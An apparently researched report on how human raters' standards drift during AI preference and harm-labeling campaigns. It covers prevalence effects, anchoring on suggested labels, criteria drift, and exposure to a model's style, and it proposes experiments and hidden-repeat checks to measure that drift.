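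Lyu and colleagues have a plausible explanation. Someone who keeps answering "no" and keeps being told this is correct learns that targets are rare, and becomes readier to say "no" when in doubt. Without feedback, a long run of "no" answers could mean that targets are rare or that the person is being too strict about what counts as a target. People who suspect they are being too strict will loosen their definition.

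Researchers separate these changes in standard from changes in ability with two measures. Let $H$ be the share of bad outputs that a rater flags and $F$ the share of good outputs that the rater flags by mistake. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\frac{z(H) + z(F)}{2}$$

The first measure, $d'$, is how well the rater can tell bad from good. The second, $c$, is the rater's criterion, or threshold for flagging. It is positive when the rater is reluctant to flag and negative when the rater flags readily.

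The table applies this to 1,000 outputs at the start of a campaign and 1,000 at the end. The rater starts by flagging 80% of bad outputs and 20% of good ones, which gives a $c$ of 0. The criterion then shifts by 0.3 in either direction, while the rater's ability stays the same.

| Batch | Bad outputs | Bad ones flagged | Good ones flagged | Total flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
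| End, same criterion | 100 | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| End, rater more reluctant to flag | 100 | 71 | 114 | 185 |
| End, rater readier to flag | 100 | 87 | 265 | 352 |

Bad outputs fall by 80%, while total flags fall by 48% if the rater holds steady, 63% if the rater becomes more reluctant to flag, and only 30% if the rater becomes readier to flag. Even the steady rater's flags are mostly wrong by the end, because there are now nine good outputs for every bad one. This happens without any drift in the rater's judgment, but it is still a problem for anyone who trains on the flags.

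Jeremy Wolfe (the vision researcher, not the exam specialist of the same surname) ran the largest of these tests, reported in *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022). Through a phone app, 803 people, many of them medical students, judged whether pictures of skin showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. Each set had 80 pictures, and either half or a fifth were melanomas. With feedback, people were clearly more reluctant to call melanoma when it was rare. Without feedback, the average criterion moved slightly in the other direction, from 0.34 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The shift in the table is ten times that size, so its last row illustrates the direction of a shift, not its likely size.

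Other results without feedback are just as uneven. Lyu and colleagues cite three face-matching studies. One found that people became more willing to report the rare kind of pair, another found a small effect in the same direction, and the third found no significant effect. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the effect in Levari's experiments is robust when people lack feedback, don't know how common the target is, and have no clear reference for what counts as one. The low-prevalence effect appears across a wider range of tasks. On this evidence, rarity is more likely to broaden what raters count as offensive than what they count as code that runs.

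It is hard to predict whether a particular pool of raters will become more or less willing to flag items. Raters may get feedback on check items but none on live items, and a project manager may mention that the new model is much safer. According to the studies that Lyu and colleagues review, knowing that targets are rare can produce the low-prevalence effect even without feedback.

Training can have a lasting influence too. In Wolfe's experiment, people who had just worked through a set with feedback were more willing to call melanoma in the next set if the earlier set had contained many melanomas, and less willing if it had contained few. The effect was as strong in the second half of the next set as in the first half, and it didn't fade significantly when people waited before continuing, in some cases for days. Sets without feedback had almost no influence on later judgments.

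Lyu and colleagues saw something similar among 12 novices who sorted blood cells into normal and cancerous. The novices first worked with feedback, and during the long final stretch of that phase only a fifth of the cells were cancerous. The feedback then stopped and the share of cancerous cells returned to half, but over the next 120 cells the novices remained just as reluctant to call a cell cancerous.

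Suppose new raters qualify on a test with feedback in which half the outputs are harmful, and then start live work in which one output in twenty is. They will probably flag too readily at first. If the test has few harmful outputs, they will probably be too reluctant to flag at first. Two groups who took different tests could therefore disagree about borderline outputs for some time, though we can't infer from skin pictures how long this would last with text.

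These shifts affect pass/fail and harm labels much more than pairwise choices, where the rater doesn't have to decide whether either output crosses a line. They do matter for pairwise choices if the interface has a "both are unacceptable" button.

The rarity of one fault might also change how much weight raters give to another. We can't test this with the dots, because they differ only in color. If raters choose on tone more often as factual errors disappear, that doesn't show that their weights have changed. When both outputs are accurate, a rater with the same weights as before will choose on tone, because nothing else separates them.

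### The previous item and the suggested answer

Standards can also shift from one item to the next. In a contrast effect, a rater judges an item more harshly after a good one and more generously after a bad one. Yeates and colleagues review three earlier experiments in which doctors scored trainees and the effect was moderate, about 0.6 standard deviations. In one experiment, it explained 24% of the variation in scores, while consistent differences in strictness between doctors explained 18%.

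In the Keele exam, however, there was no contrast effect. Examiners gave the same videos an average of 19.5 after stronger performances and 18.9 after weaker ones, a difference that is well within chance and in the opposite direction from contrast. The preceding performances differed from the video by only three or four points on average, which Yeates and colleagues suggest may have been too little to produce an effect. Judgments can also lean toward the previous item, which vision researchers call serial dependence. Wolfe cites work on it with radiologists.

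If software shuffles the items, these effects mostly act as noise, since each output is as likely to follow a good one as a bad one. They cause drift when the general quality of the outputs changes. Suppose outputs improve by one point over a campaign, and a rater subtracts a fifth of the recent average from each new score. By the end of the campaign, an output identical to one from the first week will score 0.2 points lower, and the measured improvement will be 0.8 points instead of 1. If the rater instead leans toward recent items, adding a fifth of their average to each new score, the measured improvement will be 1.2 points. The first rater would seem to have grown harsher, although they judge the same way they did on the first day.

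A forced choice should cancel most of these effects too. It would not cancel the effect if a rater who has just seen a dangerous factual error treats small errors as trivial for the next few pairs, because that changes how much weight the rater gives to accuracy.

Anchoring is the pull of a value that the rater sees before deciding, and it can be much stronger when the value is a proposed answer. Some labeling tools fill in a machine's choice and ask the rater to confirm or change it. Let $a$ be the share of items on which the rater accepts the suggestion without really judging, and $p$ the share on which the rater's own judgment would have matched it anyway. Then

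$$\text{agreement with the machine} = a + (1 - a)\,p$$

With $p$ at 70%, a rater who accepts one suggestion in ten without thinking will agree with the machine 73% of the time. If the rater comes to trust the machine and accepts four in ten without thinking, agreement rises to 82%, although the rater's own preferences haven't changed. Agreement between raters also rises, which a manager could easily mistake for better work. If two raters see the same suggestions and are otherwise independent, they will agree with each other 61% of the time at first and 70% later.

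These figures are illustrative, since how readily raters accept suggestions depends on the tool, the pay and the difficulty of the pairs. Suggestions do the most damage when they come from the reward model trained on the previous batch, because raters who accept them confirm the mistakes that the new labels were meant to find.

Raters can also anchor on their own earlier labels. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched people grade model outputs while thinking aloud. One participant twice mentioned giving an output a bad grade to stay consistent with earlier grades, without believing that the output was bad. Grading this way would make a rater's self-agreement look excellent even though the labels no longer recorded what the rater thought. A rater who recognizes a repeated item could likewise repeat their earlier label, hiding the change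 in judgment that the repeat was meant to detect.

### Criteria that form during the grading

The main finding of that study is criteria drift, in which grading outputs changes a person's idea of what a good output is. Shankar and colleagues used Twitter to recruit nine people who had experience building products on language models, including software engineers, machine learning scientists, startup executives and consultants. The participants tried out EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for model outputs and uses the developer's grades to choose between versions of each check.

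GPT-3.5-Turbo generated the outputs from 100 tweets, with instructions to identify and describe up to three well-known people or things in each and to leave out hashtags. Participants marked outputs as good or bad and had up to 40 minutes with the tool.

Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw kinds of bad output they hadn't thought of. The same five also reinterpreted their existing criteria. Two of them began with a rule that everything the model picked out had to be a proper noun, and marked an output as bad if it broke the rule even once. After seeing how often the model broke it, both wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

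Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as "#Nike" and sometimes wrote just "Nike". It was unclear whether the rule against hashtags also excluded "Nike", and the participant, who hadn't considered this before, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

Several participants refined their criteria while grading, realized they needed to change their earlier grades, and were glad the tool let them. Shankar and colleagues call this a catch-22, because people need criteria to grade outputs but also need to grade outputs to work out their criteria.

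Some criteria drift seems to be improvement. Shankar and colleagues lean toward seeing drift in general this way, and compare it with teachers who revise a grading rubric when they see what students get wrong, then regrade the earlier work. That view seems right for the hashtag question, where the old rule was ambiguous and the participant found the ambiguity by looking at real outputs. One of the two participants who graded before choosing any criteria likewise discovered rules that weren't in the model's instructions.

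The change to the proper-noun rule is harder to defend. The two participants relaxed it because the model often included common nouns, and nothing in the study suggests they had learned that common nouns were fine. The original rule may have been unrealistic, and an output with one stray common noun may still have been useful. But a standard that adjusts to fit the model's output can't be used to measure how good the model is. If the next version had been worse, the participants might have relaxed the rule again.

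The people in this study were developers, who were free to decide what they wanted from the output, whereas raters in a labeling campaign apply someone else's instructions. If one rater privately decides that "most" is good enough while a colleague sticks to "all", the same label will reflect two different standards. If the raters report the problem instead, the developer can change the instructions for everyone.

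Shankar's participants could revisit their earlier grades, but a rater in a long campaign has usually already submitted the early batches. Even if the rater's criteria have improved since, the labels from the first week still follow the old ones, so someone has to relabel those items, drop them or give them less weight.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, because participants were adapting their criteria to the outputs they saw, and new outputs could always prompt new changes. The study could not test this, since participants graded for only 40 minutes. In the large study of written school answers described earlier, raters kept to the experts' standard for weeks, but they had rubrics and close supervision.

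For a fixed set of prompts and a single model, criteria drift probably slows as the rater meets fewer new kinds of mistake. One of Shankar's participants, who had chosen criteria before grading anything, thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 or more examples first. That advice also suits a campaign's instructions, but if the developer replaces the model halfway through, raters will meet new kinds of output that the examples don't cover.

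## Whether exposure to a model's style changes what raters reward

A rater who makes 20 comparisons an hour for six hours a day reads about 4,800 outputs in four weeks. If one model wrote them all, the rater learns its stylistic habits, such as how it opens an answer, how much bold text it uses and which words it uses often. The style-exposure hypothesis is that this reading raises or lowers the feature weight the rater gives to that model's style.

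No published study appears to have tested whether exposure to a model's style changes what preference raters reward. Existing datasets can't answer the question because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note, they usually don't record what a rater saw earlier. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which people rated one chatbot every weekday for a month. Votes on public comparison sites are less relevant because each voter sees responses from many models, and experiments with melodies and odors are less relevant still.

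### How reading one model could change a choice

Weeks of labeling may change a rater's weights through fatigue or practice, whichever model wrote the outputs. The hypothesis therefore needs a comparison between models. Take a style feature $k$ on which models A and B differ, such as warmth. Let $w_k^A(t)$ be its average weight among raters who have read A for $t$ weeks, and $w_k^B(t)$ its average weight among similar raters who have read B. The hypothesis is that

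$$w_k^A(t) - w_k^B(t) \neq 0$$

If exposure to a model's style changes what raters reward, the change could stay hidden for a long time, because in many campaigns both outputs in a pair come from the same model and share its style. If the model puts headings in nearly every answer, a rater who has grown sick of headings can rarely show it by choosing between two outputs. When the developer adds a new model that doesn't use headings to the comparison, that dislike starts to affect the labels, and the developer may mistake it for evidence that the new model is better.

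Exposure could work in at least four ways, and they predict different choices.

| Route | What changes in the rater | Effect on A-versus-B choices after weeks of reading A |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | A's style becomes easier and more pleasant to read | More choices of A |
| Irritation | A's stock phrases and layouts begin to grate | Fewer choices of A |
| A new norm | A's usual output becomes the baseline for judging any output | None, if the rater judges both outputs against the same baseline |
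| A learned shortcut | The rater notices what tends to go with better answers in A's outputs, such as length | More choices of whichever output has that feature, whether A or B wrote it |

The new norm needs a closer look. A moved baseline changes every single-output rating but, like severity, cancels in a comparison.

That cancellation fails if the rater comes to see the usual output as the ideal one, so that both warmer and cooler outputs lose points. With an ideal level $g$ and a penalty of $b$ times the squared distance from it, A's lead over B is

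$$2b\,(f_A - f_B)\left(g - \frac{f_A + f_B}{2}\right)$$

The lead now depends on whether the rater's ideal lies above or below the midpoint between the two outputs. Suppose A has warmth 7, B has warmth 3 and $b$ is 0.1. A rater whose ideal is 5.5 chooses A 60% of the time. If weeks of reading a warm model raise the ideal to 6.5, the rater chooses A 77% of the time. If weeks of reading a cool model lower it to 4.5, the rate falls to 40%.

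Raters may also have good reason to adopt a shortcut, such as choosing the longer output. Suppose the longer output is better in 70% of model A's pairs, and a rater who reads carefully picks the better output 85% of the time. A rater who goes by length alone on 40% of pairs and reads the rest carefully will still be right 79% of the time, losing a little accuracy but saving a lot of reading. But if the next version of the model pads its answers, so that length no longer predicts quality, the same habit lowers the rater's accuracy to 71%. A tired rater may also judge by length, but a learned shortcut should persist after the rater has rested.

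### People who rated one chatbot for a month

The closest experiment is by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They made five versions of the language model Llama-3.1-70B, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. The warm versions joked, claimed feelings and lived experience, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers made the versions by adjusting the model's internal activations instead of giving it written instructions, which let them finely control the strength of the style.

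They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each. Participants talked with it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and after each conversation rated how engaging, likeable and helpful it was on scales from 0 to 100. About 89% completed the study.

In the first session, engagement ratings were 11 points higher among people with a warm version than among people with a cold version. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points per session and ratings of the cold versions rose by 0.19, so each accounted for roughly half of the change. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed between warm and cold versions at any stage, and the difference showed no significant trend.

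The two groups' ratings of engagingness moved toward each other, as they would if users had come to judge their chatbot against a new norm. After a few weeks, warmth would no longer seem special to one group, and coldness would no longer put off the other. Irritation alone would have lowered both groups' ratings, and familiarity alone would have raised them. Both groups' ratings would also have risen if users' ideal had shifted toward the familiar style, because each chatbot would then have been closer to what its users wanted. A combination of these effects could also produce the convergence, if people tire of a strong style and grow used to a plain one.

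The same pattern would also appear if both groups came to care less about warmth, because a warm chatbot would lose its advantage and a cold one its disadvantage. In a preference campaign, a shifted norm would cancel out because it applies equally to both outputs in a forced choice. But if the weight on warmth fell by 62%, as the gap in Kirk and colleagues' experiment did, an output that warmth alone had made a 60% favorite would win only 54% of the time. Each participant rated only one version, so we can't tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

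In another experiment, *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) found that some ratings rose over repeated conversations. For 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days, 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships. Some chatbots tailored their advice to the person and others didn't, but in every group the ratings of competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session. Feelings of closeness rose at a similar rate, while ratings of how appropriate the chatbot's responses were did not change.

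This looks like an effect of familiarity, though people may also have learned how to get better advice from the chatbot. The result is hard to reconcile with the month-long experiment, where the helpfulness of emotional conversations fell by 0.28 points per session relative to conversations about politics. Liking that rises in the first week and falls later would explain both results, but this is a guess because the experiments used different chatbots, questions and tasks.

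Both experiments suggest that drift depends on the wording of the question. Over a month, warmth lost much of its effect on ratings of "engaging", but it never had much effect on ratings of "helpful". Over five days, ratings of "useful" rose while ratings of "appropriate" stayed about the same. A campaign that asks raters which output they like better is probably more prone to drift than one that asks which output has fewer errors.

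The change would not necessarily be bad. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences, the kind developers usually train on, overestimate how much people will approve of a warm style in the long run. If so, a rater who has come to like warmth less after a month may represent a regular user better than a new rater does. This argument has limits, because a full-time rater reads far more output than nearly any user, and most of it answers other people's questions. After 4,800 outputs, a rater could be sick of a phrase that a user would see twice a week and never notice.

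### What public votes show about style over time

Public comparison sites record direct choices between two outputs, which the experiments do not. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analyzed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors write a prompt, read outputs from two anonymous models and vote for one, a tie, or "both are bad". They kept only the 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, that compared models whose versions never changed.

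For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1% over the period. Harder prompts might have caused this, but the rise was 1.30 points a month even on easy English prompts with a single question. It was 1.90 points a month when the comparison stayed within the same voter. (A "voter" here is a network address, so it may sometimes be several people.)

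People who first voted in 2024 judged the same pairs more harshly than people who first voted in 2023, starting with their first recorded vote. They must have developed this standard outside of voting on the site, probably by using better chatbots. A campaign that compares its experienced raters with fresh ones therefore can't assume that people hired in month twelve start with the same standard as people hired in month one.

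The strength of the model in the previous comparison had no measurable effect on whether voters chose "both are bad" in the next one (an estimated −0.11 points for every 100 points of rating, with a standard error of 0.09). When Chen and colleagues compared each voter's votes only with that voter's other votes, verdicts were slightly milder after a stronger model. Any effect of exposure on these votes would therefore have to build up slowly.

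Choices between the two outputs were much steadier. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend over seven months of 2024, with a margin of error of about two points either way. The share had fallen in 2023, by as much as 9.4 points from its starting level, but the 2023 data has few votes and few models. So where there are enough votes to tell, they give no sign that long experience with chatbots changes which model people prefer.

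That is a real null result, but it bears on style only indirectly. If the same models were good at both formatting and accuracy, voters could have shifted weight from formatting to accuracy without changing how often the stronger model won. Chen and colleagues also point out that an average over many pairs can hide changes in opposite directions. Their log contains no text, so it can't show whether voters tired of bold type. It does include the length of each output, so the easiest useful analysis may be to estimate how the weight each voter gives to length changes from month to month.

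In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) measured style in 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a model-comparison site that the French government launched in October 2024. After controlling for which models wrote the two outputs, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and the same increase in length with 8.3% higher odds. Of the features measured, variety of vocabulary had the largest association, at 16.8%.

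These estimates pool all the votes up to July 2026. Zilinskas and colleagues resampled the data by calendar week, and the associations with bold text and vocabulary stayed positive, but this shows only that the average was not produced by just a few weeks. The data had no user identifiers, so they also could not track how any one voter's taste changed.

Zilinskas and colleagues found that when people voted after a single question, a typical difference in bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning, equivalent to moving from an even match to 54 to 46. When people voted after two or more questions, the odds were only 3.1% higher, or about 51 to 49. People may get used to bold type after seeing a few screens of it, but users choose whether to ask another question, and the researchers warn that those who continue may differ in their goals or in the answers they have had so far.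 The association between vocabulary and winning was nearly the same in both groups.

Their figures on length show how a change in the model's outputs could be mistaken for drift in raters' style weights. Among shorter outputs, a typical difference in length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with only 6.3% among longer outputs. If the model's answers got longer from month to month during a campaign, the measured weight on length would fall sharply. An analyst might then conclude that raters had grown tired of long answers, even if their tastes had not changed. Comparing early and late labels on identical pairs avoids this error.

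Repeated judgments of style are also unreliable to begin with. *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025) describes a small side-by-side study in which the same people judged outputs twice, a month apart, and their preferences about content were more reproducible than those about style. Lower self-agreement on pairs that differ mainly in style is therefore normal, and is not evidence that raters have come to like a style more or less.

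### Recognizing a style and picking it up

Every route except perhaps familiarity probably requires people to learn what a model's writing looks like, and they clearly can. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to sort 300 English articles into human-written and AI-generated. The majority vote of the five who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article, even though they had no special training and got no feedback. In their explanations, they relied heavily on particular words, but also on subtler features of the text.

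Frequent users may have been good at telling a model's writing from a person's for other reasons, since nobody assigned them to use chatbots. That task may also be easier than telling one model from another. Still, a rater who has read thousands of a model's outputs can probably often guess which of two outputs came from that model. This would weaken the usual safeguard of hiding the models' names. A rater who knows that the developer is testing a new version, and can tell which output came from it, may choose on that basis even if their taste has not changed.

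Recognizing a model's style also doesn't show that people like it. Evidence that people adopt a chatbot's vocabulary may not settle the question either. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) tracked 3,535 words in science and technology podcasts before and after ChatGPT's release, and compared each word's frequency with an estimate of what it would have been without the release. Among the 36 words that ChatGPT favors most, 15 showed a credible change at the release. Of the twelve with the clearest changes, eleven became more common and one, "underscore", less common. The average increase across the 36 was more than twice what chance would plausibly produce.

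The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a second analysis that found the same result in 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech. The lack of scripts matters because some podcasters read from them, and ChatGPT may have written a few. The review also cites evidence that people adjust their vocabulary to a conversation partner more strongly when they believe the partner is a computer.

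People do pick up some of the favored words, though 21 of the 36 showed no credible change. Picking up a word doesn't show that raters will reward it, since people often adopt a colleague's pet phrase while finding it tiresome.

The vocabulary evidence is more relevant to a possible feedback loop. The same review found that architecture and training data don't explain models' overuse of certain words, and it attributes the overuse to training on human feedback. If raters reward a word, the model uses it more, people get used to it, and later raters may reward it again. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of the same phenomenon, is more cautious and describes the cause of one of the main findings as unsettled. It also cites work in which readers preferred less human-like output in many settings, so not all raters start out fond of a chatty style.

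Glickman and Sharot (2024) found a loop of this kind for judgments in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, which reports experiments with 1,401 people. AI systems amplified biases in human judgments, and people who then interacted with those systems became more biased themselves. The effect was significantly larger than when people interacted with other people, and participants often didn't realize how much the AI had influenced them. This is good evidence that repeated contact with an AI can change a person's judgment. But the influence came from the AI's judgments, so it is closer to the suggested labels discussed earlier than to the influence of a writing style, because a rater comparing two answers isn't given a single verdict to adopt.

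Deliberate training can also change how people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), training people to follow a particular preference model, meaning a rule that links choices to an underlying goal, moved their choices toward it. Such a rule might be to judge a stretch of behavior by what it achieved or by the quality of the decisions in it. Changing the wording of the question also moved choices toward the intended rule, though the effect was significant only for some rules in some settings.

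The tasks involved sequences of decisions, not written answers, and the people were following instructions. They still show that the basis of a person's choices can change while the person keeps answering the same kind of question. The style-exposure hypothesis concerns whether this also happens when nobody is trying to cause it.

There is the least evidence for learned shortcuts. Raters do reward length, and *WorldPM* (2025), a study of preference models trained at large scale, found that human labels correlate more with length than with formatting marks. The trained models' predictions correlated with style more strongly than the human labels did, so training could amplify even a small shift in the weight raters give to style. But these correlations reflect a single point in time, and none of these studies followed raters long enough to see a habit form over weeks.

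### Repetition in music, odors and faces

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied the mere exposure effect, in which people come to like something more just because they have encountered it before. Bornstein and Craver-Lemley, in *Mere exposure effect*, count more than 400 published studies of the effect, covering drawings, music, real words and nonsense words. They also name boredom as a limit, since liking tends to fall after many exposures.

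The size of the exposure effect depends on the material. *Headlines win elections* reviews earlier work and finds reliable effects at around 10 presentations, with reversals for some kinds of material at 30 or more. Its own experiment showed people made-up news headlines about political candidates 40 times. Earlier studies had found the smallest effect on liking at that number, but the exposure still changed how people voted.

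Raters may tire of a model's style more slowly than they would of a single picture or headline, because the outputs keep changing while the style stays the same. A rater gets through 40 outputs in the first hour, so if a style worked like a single item, any gain from familiarity would end on the first day and liking would decline for the rest of the campaign. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes a theory in which people like a thing more while they are still learning it and get bored once they have learned it, which happens sooner with simple things. If so, raters would tire first of the simplest stylistic habits, such as a stock opening sentence.

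*Changing the Tune* reports the most relevant music experiment, which repeated a type of music rather than a particular piece. People heard one, two, four or eight pieces that expressed the same emotion, then rated music with that emotion and music with a contrasting one. The more pieces they had heard, the less they liked music with the repeated emotion, while their liking for the contrasting music showed no trend. After eight pieces, they significantly preferred the contrasting music. If writing styles have the same effect, raters will favor whichever model they haven't been reading. But the experiment took place in one sitting, and a preference for variety that develops within an hour may not last until the next day.

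Other experiments found the opposite effect or none. In *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect*, 21 people liked melodies they had heard 32 times better than ones they had never heard, though the result was barely significant and fewer hearings made no clear difference. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* found no effect of exposure on how much 24 students liked portraits. The Psychologist reports a null result for faces. The researchers suspect that people don't like to say they dislike someone's face, a reluctance raters don't have about a chatbot's prose.

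*The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness* (Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues, 2015) may explain some of this inconsistency. Participants smelled the same odors over several sessions. They came to find neutral and mildly pleasant odors more pleasant, but their opinion of unpleasant and very pleasant ones didn't change. If the same holds for model outputs, raters would warm to a style they were indifferent to but keep disliking one they disliked from the start.

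This literature makes it plausible that weeks of exposure to a model's style change what raters reward, but it gives no sound basis for predicting the direction. The month-long study of chatbot ratings deserves more weight than all of it, but doesn't establish whether exposure would change raters' forced choices between responses.

### An experiment that would settle it

Answering this question requires an experiment, but a fairly simple one would do. A developer picks two models, A and B, that are about equally good but differ in style. The developer randomly assigns each rater to spend four weeks comparing pairs of outputs from only A or only B. All the raters then judge the same A-versus-B pairs without being told which model wrote which output. If the two groups choose A at different rates, exposure caused the difference, because the raters were assigned at random.

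Chen and colleagues propose a similar study that varies quality by having people use stronger or weaker AI before they judge the same saved pairs. A study of style should instead keep the content the same, most reliably by using one model in both conditions and changing its manner, as in Kirk and colleagues' experiment. Some of the final pairs could also contain the same answer written in each style. As Zilinskas and colleagues note, it takes an experiment with fixed content to tell whether people are responding to presentation or to the quality that often comes with it.

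The number of raters follows from the smallest difference worth finding. Suppose B's readers choose A 50% of the time and A's readers choose it 55% of the time. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the number of independent judgments in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\big]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560$$

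Judgments by one rater aren't independent, because someone who likes warmth will like it in many pairs. If $m$ is the number of judgments per rater and $\rho$ is the correlation between two judgments by the same rater, the number of raters in each group is

$$\frac{n\,\big[1 + (m - 1)\rho\big]}{m}$$

With 50 judgments per rater and a correlation of 0.05, the bracketed term is 3.45 and each group needs 108 raters. Nobody seems to have published this correlation for style choices, so it's worth checking how much the number of raters needed depends on it.

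| Judgments per rater | Raters per group if correlation is 0.02 | If 0.05 | If 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 108 | 153 | 227 |
| 50 | 62 | 108 | 185 |
| 200 | 39 | 86 | 164 |

Extra judgments from the same raters soon stop helping. At a correlation of 0.05, detecting a five-point difference requires at least 78 raters in each group, however many judgments each rater gives, so a developer with only 20 raters cannot run this experiment.

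Raters will also drop out. If 11% leave, as in the month-long chatbot study, each group has to start with 122 people to finish with 108. The remaining raters will seem to have grown fond of A's style if those who dislike it quit, so the developer should ask everyone, including those who stopped early, to do the final comparisons.

Testing raters before the exposure would be worthwhile. If every rater also judges 50 A-versus-B pairs on the first day, the analyst can adjust for where each person started. In the best case, where tastes would otherwise have stayed the same, this reduces the number of raters needed per group from 108 to about 52. The test would also detect a change that comparing the groups would miss. Suppose four weeks of reading made everyone care less about warmth, whichever model they read, which is one explanation of the month-long ratings. Both groups would then choose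 the warmer model less often than on the first day, but at the same rate as each other. The developer would see the fall but couldn't tell whether reading the outputs or labeling in general had caused it.

If A's readers end up choosing A more often than B's readers do, either group's preferences may have shifted. A third group that reads an even mix of A and B would give a point of comparison. Repeating the final test after two weeks away from the work would distinguish temporary irritation from a lasting habit.

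Raters' shortcuts need their own analysis because they may not favor either model. The developer could include pairs in which the longer output is worse, and count how often each group prefers it. If length was a good guide to quality in A's outputs but a poor one in B's, raters who had read A's outputs should choose the longer output more often.

With 108 raters in each group, the margin of error is about 3.5 points either way. A result near zero would therefore rule out large effects of exposure on these pairs, but not a two-point shift, or a larger shift between models with more distinctive styles.

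A developer who already has two models in labeling needs extra rater time only for the tests, because the four weeks of exposure are ordinary paid work that produces ordinary labels. At 20 comparisons an hour, a test of 50 comparisons takes each rater two and a half hours. The first-day and final tests therefore take 540 hours each across 216 raters. The only step the developer can't add afterward is randomly assigning raters to models, which has to happen before the first batch goes out.

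## Checks to build into a campaign before it starts

Besides arranging random assignment, a developer who wants to compare raters' early standards with their later ones needs to plan the comparison before labeling starts. It requires early judgments on material that raters can judge again, and a record of who made them and when. Once the first weeks are over, nobody can find out how the raters would have judged a pair then.

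### Hidden repeats

A hidden repeat is a pair that a rater has already labeled and later sees again without being told. The pair and the person haven't changed, so a different label must come from random inconsistency or a change in the rater's standard. The check doesn't require a correct answer, and *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) argues that this makes self-consistency checks especially valuable for subjective labels, where raters can reasonably disagree with each other but each rater should still be consistent.

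Repeats can't tell learning from drift, and they fail if the rater remembers the earlier answer and copies it.

There is little evidence on how long to wait before showing a rater the same item again. *Consistency is Key* searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found 56 that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of those didn't give enough detail to work out the delay, and most of the others repeated items within the same session. Two papers compared delays. In one, people matched words between a text and its translation, and their consistency fell steadily as the delay rose from one week to two weeks to a month. In the other, ratings became less consistent as the delay grew from a few minutes to a few days.

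Fading memory probably explains some of that decline in self-agreement. If so, raters will agree with their earlier labels less after six weeks than after one, even if their standards haven't changed, and a manager would need to repeat items after both short and long delays to interpret the results.

The choice of which pairs to repeat matters as much as the delay. Suppose a rater gives steadily more weight to warmth over ten weeks. If every repeat comes two weeks after the original, each one captures only two weeks of change, and self-agreement stays flat. Repeating pairs from the first two weeks until the end of the campaign captures the accumulated change. Most repeats should therefore be early pairs, with a few pairs from the previous day or two to measure ordinary inconsistency.

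When the software repeats a pair, it should also swap the two outputs' positions. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) did this after a substantial delay with raters who judged how similar two responses were. In preference labeling, a rater who always picks the output on the left would agree with themselves every time if the order stayed the same, and never if it was reversed.

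### How often people repeat their own labels

Before reading anything into a campaign's self-agreement, a manager needs to know what is normal. The figures below are raw percentages.

| Judgment | Raters | Delay | Same label both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference between two chatbot outputs | 10 | 3 days | 68.0% |
| Whether a text is offensive | 16 | 2 weeks | 74.4% |
| Sentiment of a text | 16 | 2 weeks | 69.2% |
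| Whether one sentence follows from another | 16 | 2 weeks | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 16 | 2 weeks | 80.5% |

The last four rows come from an experiment in *Consistency is Key*, with 50 items per task. The researchers picked items on which earlier raters had disagreed, so ordinary items would probably give higher figures. But the average of 74.2% is close to an earlier result in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability* (Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran, 2023), where crowd workers repeated 74.5% of their hate-speech labels over a similar period.

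The 16 raters' average self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%. With only 200 items each, chance alone would produce roughly half of that variation. So few repeats are not enough to rank raters, let alone to justify dismissing the lowest-ranked.

The preference figure comes from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair was written with access to facts about them, and the other without. Three days later, ten participants rejudged 75 of the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same side 73.9% of the time when they had called one answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. That gap could be due to chance, because it is based on 46 strong preferences and 29 slight ones. The overall figure of 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Agreement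 may be a little higher when raters have to pick a side, because these participants could answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change.

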